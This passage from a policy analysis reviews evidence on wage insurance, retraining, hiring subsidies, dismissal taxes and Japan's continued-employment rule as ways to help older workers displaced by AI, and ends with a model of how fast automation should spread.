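In Canada, Bloom and colleagues (2001) offered the insurance to a random sample of displaced workers in five cities. The design was strong, but the sample was small, few people received payments, and the effects were modest. In a follow-up survey, people most often said the obstacle was finding a suitable full-time job in time. Hyman and colleagues note that more than 30 percent of the eligible Americans who returned to work took longer than 26 weeks, so a 26-week deadline like Canada's would have excluded them.

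The US pilot program, which ran from 2002 until 2009, had the same 26-week deadline as Canada's and also attracted few people. Many more signed up after Congress dropped the deadline, but Congress loosened other rules at the same time, so the deadline may not have been the only problem. Low benefits clearly weren't the problem in Canada, where the program paid 75 percent of the gap between old and new earnings.

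Germany's wage insurance program covered displaced workers aged 50 and over. Stephan and colleagues (2016) gave some of these workers information about the program and compared them with others. Awareness increased but participation barely rose, perhaps because workers had to apply before starting a new job. With so few extra participants, the estimated effects on employment were too imprecise to show whether the insurance worked. Earlier German researchers had also found little effect. They reported that job centers took little interest in programs for older workers and that approval was hard to get for jobs without a union contract.

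These results are stronger evidence against strict conditions than against wage insurance itself. Still, only one program has produced clearly good results, and one research team did the main evaluation.

### Proposals for workers displaced by AI

Congress let the authorization for Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse in 2022, which closed wage insurance to newly displaced workers. Since 2025, several economists and organizations have proposed bringing the insurance back for people who lose their jobs to AI.

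Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, proposes an "AI Adjustment Insurance" that combines wage insurance with retraining and longer unemployment benefits for workers displaced by AI. She modeled it on Trade Adjustment Assistance, according to Empiricrafting's *Ioana Marinescu on Insuring Workers*. The program is meant for temporary unemployment from AI. If jobs became permanently scarce, Marinescu would rely more on a universal cash payment, since paying people to search faster would do little good without jobs for them to find.

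The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a center-left think tank, proposes federal wage insurance for mid- or late-career workers because retraining alone may not replace their lost income. It uses a 56-year-old as its example. Robert Litan, who was already promoting wage insurance in the 1980s, makes a related proposal in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026), which gives costs for a new program to protect workers from AI disruption.

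AI companies have endorsed the idea too. Anthropic (2026) lists government-funded wage insurance among the measures that make sense even while unemployment is only about 5 percent, though it calls the Canadian and German evidence "less encouraging". Under OpenAI's plan, according to Gadget Review's *OpenAI’s Plan to Save Your Job*, wage insurance would begin automatically, but only after job losses from AI passed a set threshold. By then many people would already have been out of work for months, but the American evidence suggests that the insurance helps most by getting people hired early.

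Congress has shown more interest in training and data than in wage insurance. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on AI and jobs between March 2025 and March 2026, which mainly aimed to measure AI's effects and support training. In October 2026 Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released a bill that would pay "Transition Wages" to workers displaced by AI who are studying or retraining for better-paid jobs, according to the committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). The bill would also double unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). A 60-year-old who takes a lower-paid job right away would get nothing from either measure.

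The old income limit would also exclude many office workers. In Sanzenbacher's study, older workers in the more exposed half of the sample earned an average of about $73,000 a year. If a worker earning that much took a 19 percent pay cut, the median loss that Chan and Stevens found, the new job would pay about $59,000. That worker would lose about $14,000 a year and still get no payment under the trade program's rules.

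### Proving that AI caused a layoff

A program only for people displaced by AI needs a way to identify them. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, workers or their representatives petitioned the Labor Department, and an investigator decided whether trade had caused the layoffs at their workplace. Investigators could demand company records, but they still needed considerable discretion to separate the effects of trade from those of automation, and the outcome depended partly on which investigator got the case. Over the program's history, investigators approved about 61 percent of petitions.

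It would be harder to establish that AI caused a layoff than that trade did. An investigator can check whether a factory's customers switched to imports or whether its owner moved production abroad. Suppose an insurance company buys AI software in March, loses a large client in June and dismisses 40 claims clerks in September. To decide whether AI was the cause, an investigator would have to work out how many clerks the company would have kept without the software. A translator could also lose her job at an agency that has never used AI, because its clients now use a chatbot. GovAI considers it an open question whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI.

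Employers' explanations wouldn't settle whether AI caused a layoff, because the program would give them new reasons to misreport the cause. They would blame AI if that got their former employees extra benefits at no cost to the company, and they would blame something else if the government charged them for AI layoffs.

Slow decisions would also defeat the purpose, because wage insurance can only change how people look for work if they know they have it while they are looking. In one survey, only 53 percent of workers eligible for Trade Adjustment Assistance had heard of its wage insurance. If a clerk is laid off in September and the government doesn't approve the layoff until May, she may already have turned down a job she would have taken with the insurance.

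One way to avoid having to prove that AI caused each job loss is to cover everyone in occupations with high AI exposure. That would be quick, but it would include people who lost their jobs for other reasons and might leave out a warehouse worker replaced by an AI-driven robot. Ignoring the cause is simpler, because an official can confirm that an employer closed an office or abolished a position far more easily than determine why. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* favors strengthening the ordinary safety net over inventing special programs.

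Covering all of the roughly 2.5 million Americans displaced in a typical year would cost about $7.8 billion a year before any savings, if they cost as much per person as the eligible workers in the 2024 study. That compares with less than $1 billion for the whole of Trade Adjustment Assistance. Limiting coverage to people over 50 would cost much less. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil recommends designing and piloting wage insurance now. A pilot that covered every displaced worker over 50 in some cities and none in others could show whether the insurance still works at 60, and whether it hurts younger job seekers in the same cities.

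## Retraining, hiring subsidies and job protection

Wage insurance does not help a 60-year-old who gets no job offers. Governments have also tried to keep older people in work by retraining them, paying employers to hire them, and making it harder or more expensive to dismiss them.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance as a test of retraining

Trade Adjustment Assistance, the US program that offered wage insurance, was mainly a retraining program. Between 2001 and 2016, a typical participant received about $7,500 a year for courses and $15,000 a year in extended unemployment benefits, which required them to stay enrolled.

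Early evaluations were discouraging. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) describes a 2012 study by the research firm Mathematica that compared participants with other unemployed people. After four years, participants had almost caught up in employment and earnings but had not made up for the time they spent in class. Mathematica put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. Its researchers warned that the Great Recession might have distorted the results and that four years might be too short to measure the full benefit, though four years may be most of a 60-year-old's remaining working life.

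The two groups may also have differed in ways the data didn't capture, since people choose whether to enroll. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, got around this by using the differences in how strict the program's investigators were. The Labor Department assigned cases largely according to who had time for another one, so two similar groups from the same industry could get different answers by luck:

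Effect of approval = difference in later earnings between lenient and strict investigators' cases ÷ difference in their approval rates

If workers with a lenient investigator were 6 percentage points more likely to be approved and later earned $600 a year more on average, approval would raise annual earnings by $600 ÷ 0.06, or $10,000.

Hyman followed about 300,000 displaced workers in 24 states and Washington, D.C. Approved workers gave up roughly $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but over ten years they earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers whose applications had failed. About two-thirds of the gain came from more time employed and one-third from higher wages. The yearly gain shrank and disappeared by the tenth year. A 2022 version of *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* reports the same results.

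These estimates are imprecise, and the average yearly gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice the main estimate. But Hyman measured the effect of being approved, and many approved workers never enrolled, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

### What a fading gain means near retirement

Hyman's sample covered people aged 22 to 65, with an average age of about 44, but the paper doesn't report separate results for older workers. It compares states where courses were longer than usual with states where they were shorter. Adding up the yearly estimates shows how long it took an average worker in each group of states to gain more than they had lost.

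| Time since the decision | Total gain, states with longer courses | Total gain, states with shorter courses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | −$13,400 | −$5,000 |
| 3 years | −$9,000 | +$5,000 |
| 5 years | +$5,600 | +$29,100 |
| 7 years | +$21,900 | +$43,800 |
| 10 years | +$43,300 | +$58,600 |

The yearly gains faded only in the states with shorter courses. Hyman suggests that those courses taught skills employers wanted at the time but that soon went out of date. Fading gains are a serious drawback for a 35-year-old, but a 58-year-old who plans to retire at 67 has little use for a gain in the tenth year and is better served by a course that produces gains early. However, most of the yearly estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and the two groups of states may differ in ways other than course length.

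Older workers may also gain less from retraining than the average participant. In places with high unemployment, retraining made people about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labor market and 28 points more likely to change industry. The overall gain seems to have come mainly from people who made these changes, which older workers do less often. Hyman also notes that people near retirement may be willing to take a course in order to receive unemployment benefits for longer. A 62-year-old who enrolls for that reason may never look for a job in the new field.

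Many participants trained for jobs that AI can now partly do. Between 2001 and 2007, the most common occupations they trained for included office clerk and transcribing-machine operator, as well as medical assistant and nursing aide. Someone who retrained as a clerk at 55 in 2003 would have retired before generative AI arrived, but a 55-year-old who trains for an office job in 2026 can't assume it will last until retirement.

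Older people may learn as much from a course as younger people. In *Should We Teach Old Dogs New Tricks?*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan studied community college courses taken by displaced workers in Washington State in the 1990s. Among people aged 35 and over, a year of courses raised later earnings by about 8 percent for men and 10 percent for women, much the same as for younger people. The older group's total return was lower because they had fewer years left to benefit. But most people over 35 are far from retirement, so the study can't show whether people in their late fifties would gain as much.

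Retraining is also expensive for the government, costing up to about $40,000 per person for two years of training and benefits. Hyman estimates that society earned a return of between 0 and 9 percent a year, depending on how much the taxes that funded the program harmed the economy. Unlike wage insurance, retraining didn't bring in enough extra tax to pay for itself.

### What the review of 207 studies says about age

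*What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015; published in a journal in 2018) combined 857 estimates from 207 studies of programs in many countries that offered unemployed people training, help with job search or subsidized jobs. The review is often cited as evidence that such programs work less well for older people. The table shows the average effect on the share of participants with a job, in percentage points.

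| Age of participants | Within 1 year | 1–2 years | Over 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | +1.7 | +6.7 | +10.5 |
| Under 25 | +2.9 | +2.7 | +0.2 |
| 25 and over | +0.1 | +4.5 | +4.6 |

"Older" in this review means 25 and over. Programs limited to that group did worse than programs open to everyone, even after Card and colleagues adjusted for differences in program type and country. But the group includes both 30-year-olds and 60-year-olds, so the result provides almost no evidence about people near retirement. The long-term figures for the two narrower age groups are also based on only a few estimates.

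The review also found that training worked better for people who had been out of work for a long time, as displaced older workers often have. It found no clear advantage for programs longer than nine months over shorter ones. This fits the early gains in Hyman's short-course states, though Hyman found that the benefits of longer courses lasted longer.

### Short courses in AI

Given both findings, short, practical AI training seems a reasonable choice for a 58-year-old who already knows the job. A bookkeeper, for example, might spend two weeks learning to check AI-prepared accounts. She would lose little pay and could use her existing knowledge instead of starting again in a new occupation.

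Older workers are less likely to get such training. Across rich countries, about a third of people aged 60 to 65 take part in training of any kind, compared with more than half of those aged 25 to 44, according to OECD figures cited in *Too Old to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026). The gap appears to be wider for AI training. In a 2024 survey by the staffing company Randstad, about one in five baby boomers said they had been offered it, compared with nearly half of Generation Z workers. Some of the difference probably reflects the different jobs the two groups do, but employers may also expect older workers to retire too soon to justify the training. That is a weak reason to refuse a two-week course, which could pay for itself within months.

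No trial yet seems to have followed older workers after AI training to see whether they kept their jobs, found new ones or earned more. The closest is the résumé experiment by Stephany and colleagues, in which AI certificates made recruiters more willing to interview older applicants, but nobody in that experiment was hired.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in AI-exposed occupations in Denmark to official pay records. Employees used chatbots much more when their employers encouraged it, but the effects on their earnings and hours were close to zero. The data end in 2024, before AI agents were in wide use, so training could be worth more now. Training could also help people keep jobs they would otherwise lose, which would not show up as a raise.

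Randomized trials of job-specific training in other fields are more encouraging. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed American programs that train low-wage workers for particular industries, such as information technology and health care. The programs raised earnings substantially, mostly by getting people into better-paid occupations. They also screened applicants and worked closely with employers. But few participants were near retirement, and a hospital may be less willing to hire a newly trained 60-year-old than a newly trained 30-year-old.

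### Paying employers to hire older workers

Training can't help much if employers avoid older applicants for reasons other than skills. Besides age discrimination, which is illegal, the Congressional Research Service (2008) points to lawful concerns about cost, such as health insurance. A subsidy can offset such costs, but the government usually can't tell which subsidized workers employers would have hired anyway.

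Suppose employers would hire 100 older people a year without a subsidy and 105 with one. If the government pays €5,000 for each person hired, it spends €525,000 to create five jobs:

Cost per extra job = €525,000 ÷ 5 = €105,000

Finland tested a subsidy for older low-wage workers from 2006 to 2010. Employers could claim up to €220 a month for each full-time employee over 54 who earned between €900 and €2,000 a month. At a wage of €1,400, this covered about 16 percent of pay. *The Employment Effects of Low-Wage Subsidies* (Huttunen, Pirttilä and Uusitalo, 2013) compared changes in employment among people just old enough to qualify with changes among slightly younger people, and compared low-paid with better-paid workers. The subsidy had no effect on the employment rate, but it made part-time workers more likely to move into full-time jobs.

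Employers could claim the Finnish subsidy for people they already employed, so a large part of it was bound to pay for jobs that would have existed anyway. Germany subsidized only new hires, but the results were hardly better. *Do Hiring Subsidies Reduce Unemployment Among Older Workers?* (Boockmann, Zwick and colleagues, 2012) studied a change in the law that made more unemployed people over 50 eligible and a later one that reversed it. It found consistent evidence of extra hiring only among women in eastern Germany. For everyone else, the subsidies went mostly to employers who would have hired the same people without them.

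The German study measures the effect on people who gained or lost eligibility through the legal changes, so a subsidy aimed at a harder-to-place group might work better. Card and colleagues found that subsidized private-sector jobs helped the long-term unemployed more than other groups. Across all participants, these jobs raised employment by an average of about 21 percentage points after more than two years, more than any other type of program. But that average is based on only 16 estimates, and the effects did not grow when the researchers tracked the same programs over time.

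Employers may take a subsidy as a warning if it is limited to people they are already reluctant to hire. In an experiment in Dayton, Ohio, in the early 1980s, welfare recipients with wage-subsidy vouchers were less likely to find work than those without them. Burtless (1985), in *Are Targeted Wage Subsidies Harmful?*, suggests that the vouchers stigmatized job seekers. A payment offered only for hiring people over 60 could likewise confirm an employer's suspicion that they are less productive. Wage insurance avoids this problem because it is paid to the worker, and the employer need not know about it.

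### France's tax on dismissing older workers

In 1987 France began taxing employers that dismissed older workers. The tax at first covered workers aged 55 and over, and later those aged 50 and over. By the end of the 1990s it could reach a year of the dismissed worker's pay at larger firms. It was meant to stop companies from passing the cost of early retirement on to the unemployment insurance system.

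Such a tax can discourage hiring, much as the risk of an age discrimination suit can. This effect became measurable in 1992, when firms stopped having to pay the tax on people they had hired after the age of 50. *The perverse effects of partial employment protection reform* (Behaghel, Crépon and Sédillot, 2008) compares how quickly unemployed people just above and below that age found jobs before and after the change. The rate at which people over 50 found jobs rose by a third to a half relative to the younger group.

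The tax had evidently discouraged employers from hiring people over 50. But some of their relative gain may have come from firms choosing them over slightly younger job seekers. A firm that hired a 48-year-old after 1992 would still owe the tax if it dismissed that person at 52, so it had a reason to hire a 51-year-old instead.

The tax did less to protect people who already had jobs. Behaghel and colleagues found a sizable effect on layoffs only after 1998, when the rates were highest. For much of its history, the tax therefore made it harder for older people to get hired without clearly making older employees less likely to be laid off. France abolished it in 2008. A government that wanted to tax AI-related dismissals of older staff could avoid most of the harm to hiring by exempting new hires from the start, but it would probably need a high rate to prevent many layoffs.

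### Japan's duty to keep people on after 60

Many Japanese companies require employees to retire at 60, the lowest mandatory retirement age the law allows. As the government raised the pension age, people risked going several years without a salary or a full pension. Since April 2006, employers have had to close that gap by raising their retirement age, abolishing it, or offering continued employment. This requirement covered people up to 62 at first and up to 65 from 2013. Employers could initially exclude some workers under agreements with staff representatives, but the government phased out that exception by 2025.

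Kondo and Shigeoka (2017), in *The Effectiveness of Demand-Side Government Intervention to Promote Elderly Employment*, compared men who turned 60 just after the duty began with slightly older men. The younger men were more likely to be working in their early sixties, with the increase mainly at large firms. Small firms often have trouble recruiting, so many were probably already keeping workers past 60.

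Most companies chose continued employment, typically by rehiring people on one-year contracts at lower pay. In a case that reached Japan's Supreme Court in 2018, a trucking company had rehired drivers to do the same work for about 20 percent less. The court allowed most of the pay difference, partly because the drivers had already received a retirement payment and would soon draw pensions. But it ruled that the company couldn't deny them a bonus for perfect attendance.

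The system works largely because of the pay cut. Japanese pay traditionally rises with length of service, so a 60-year-old may cost much more than a 40-year-old who does similar work. Rehiring lets the employer lower the salary without dismissing anyone. The government also pays a benefit, much like wage insurance, to people aged 60 to 64 whose pay has dropped by more than a quarter. It cut the maximum benefit from 15 to 10 percent of the new wage for people who turned 60 in April 2025 or later.

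A US employer couldn't copy this arrangement, because age discrimination law bans mandatory retirement in most jobs. The Japanese rule protects only people who reach 60 with an employer, so it doesn't help someone who lost a job at 57. It could also give a firm that is replacing staff with AI a reason to offer buyouts before employees turn 60.

### An aging workforce and the speed of automation

All of these policies are meant to help older workers adjust to change. *Too Old to Adjust* instead examines how fast the change should come. Levy Yeyati built a mathematical model in which automation spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Displaced workers enter a retraining system with limited capacity, and each eventually either finishes and finds other work or gives up and leaves the labor force permanently.

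Levy Yeyati assumes that older people do worse in this system. In the main example, 20 percent of younger trainees finish each year, compared with 12 percent of older ones. The yearly chance of giving up depends on how crowded the system is and on pay in the jobs that automation has not reached:

Younger workers = 0.02 + 0.12 × congestion − 0.15 × wage

Older workers = 0.05 + 0.12 × congestion − 0.1125 × wage

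If the result is negative, nobody gives up. Congestion is the number of newly displaced people divided by the number the system can retrain, so it rises when automation speeds up. The table shows the share of people who would eventually leave the labor force if congestion stayed constant and the wage were 1.

| Congestion | Younger workers who leave for good | Older workers who leave for good |
|---|---|---|
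| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 32% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 49% |

When congestion rises from 0.5 to 1, only older workers are harmed. This is why Levy Yeyati concludes that fast automation and an aging workforce do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. But this holds only if there is a period when older people are giving up and younger ones are not. When congestion rises from 1 to 1.5, both groups lose about the same number of people.

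In the model, the best speed of automation is lower when more of the displaced workers are old. Expanding retraining raises that speed and helps more when the workforce is older, but aging countries have less money for it because they spend more on pensions and health care. Waiting also has a drawback, because the workforce keeps aging. A country could do better by starting earlier, but only under conditions far from those in real economies.

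The model can also fit the evidence that AI has so far mostly affected young people. In an extension, automation displaces mainly younger workers until it has spread halfway, and mainly older ones after that. Young people can then account for most of the early job losses while older people still account for most of those who never return to work. This is a possibility Levy Yeyati built into the model, not a forecast.

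The model's most questionable assumption is that a permanent exit is 50 percent worse when the person is old, even though older workers have fewer years of earnings left to lose. There may be good reason to worry more about them, since they have less chance to recover, but a government that counted lost working years would reach a less cautious conclusion about speed. The model also treats every exit as a loss, though some people would be happy to retire.

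The model also doesn't include a way to slow automation down. It assumes a planner who sets the speed for the whole economy, but in practice thousands of firms each decide for themselves. A government could tax AI that replaces workers or require notice before large layoffs, but it would give up some of the gains from AI, and firms in other countries might not slow down. Expanding retraining is easier, but the case for it depends on courses that work for people in their late fifties, and research has not yet shown that they do.

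### The policies compared

| Policy | Target group | Measured effect | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US trade retraining | Workers displaced by trade, all ages | About $50,000 more earned over ten years | Up to about $40,000 per person | No separate results for older workers |
| Short AI courses | Mostly current employees | More interview offers in an experiment; effect on jobs unknown | Usually low | Employers offer them less to older workers |
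| Finnish wage subsidy | Low-paid full-time workers over 54 | No rise in employment; some moves to full-time work | Up to €220 a month per worker | Paid for people already employed |
| German hiring subsidy | Unemployed people over 50 | Extra hiring only among women in the east | Part of the new worker's wage | Mostly paid for hires that would have happened anyway |
| French dismissal tax | Employees over 50 | Clear drop in layoffs only at the highest rates | Up to a year's pay per dismissal, paid by the employer | Discouraged hiring until new hires were exempt |
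| Japanese continued employment | Employees reaching 60 | More men working in their early sixties, mainly at large firms | Lower pay for workers, higher staff costs for employers | No help for people who lose jobs before 60 |
| Slower automation | Everyone in jobs at risk | None measured; result comes from a model | Delayed gains from AI | No practical way to set the speed |
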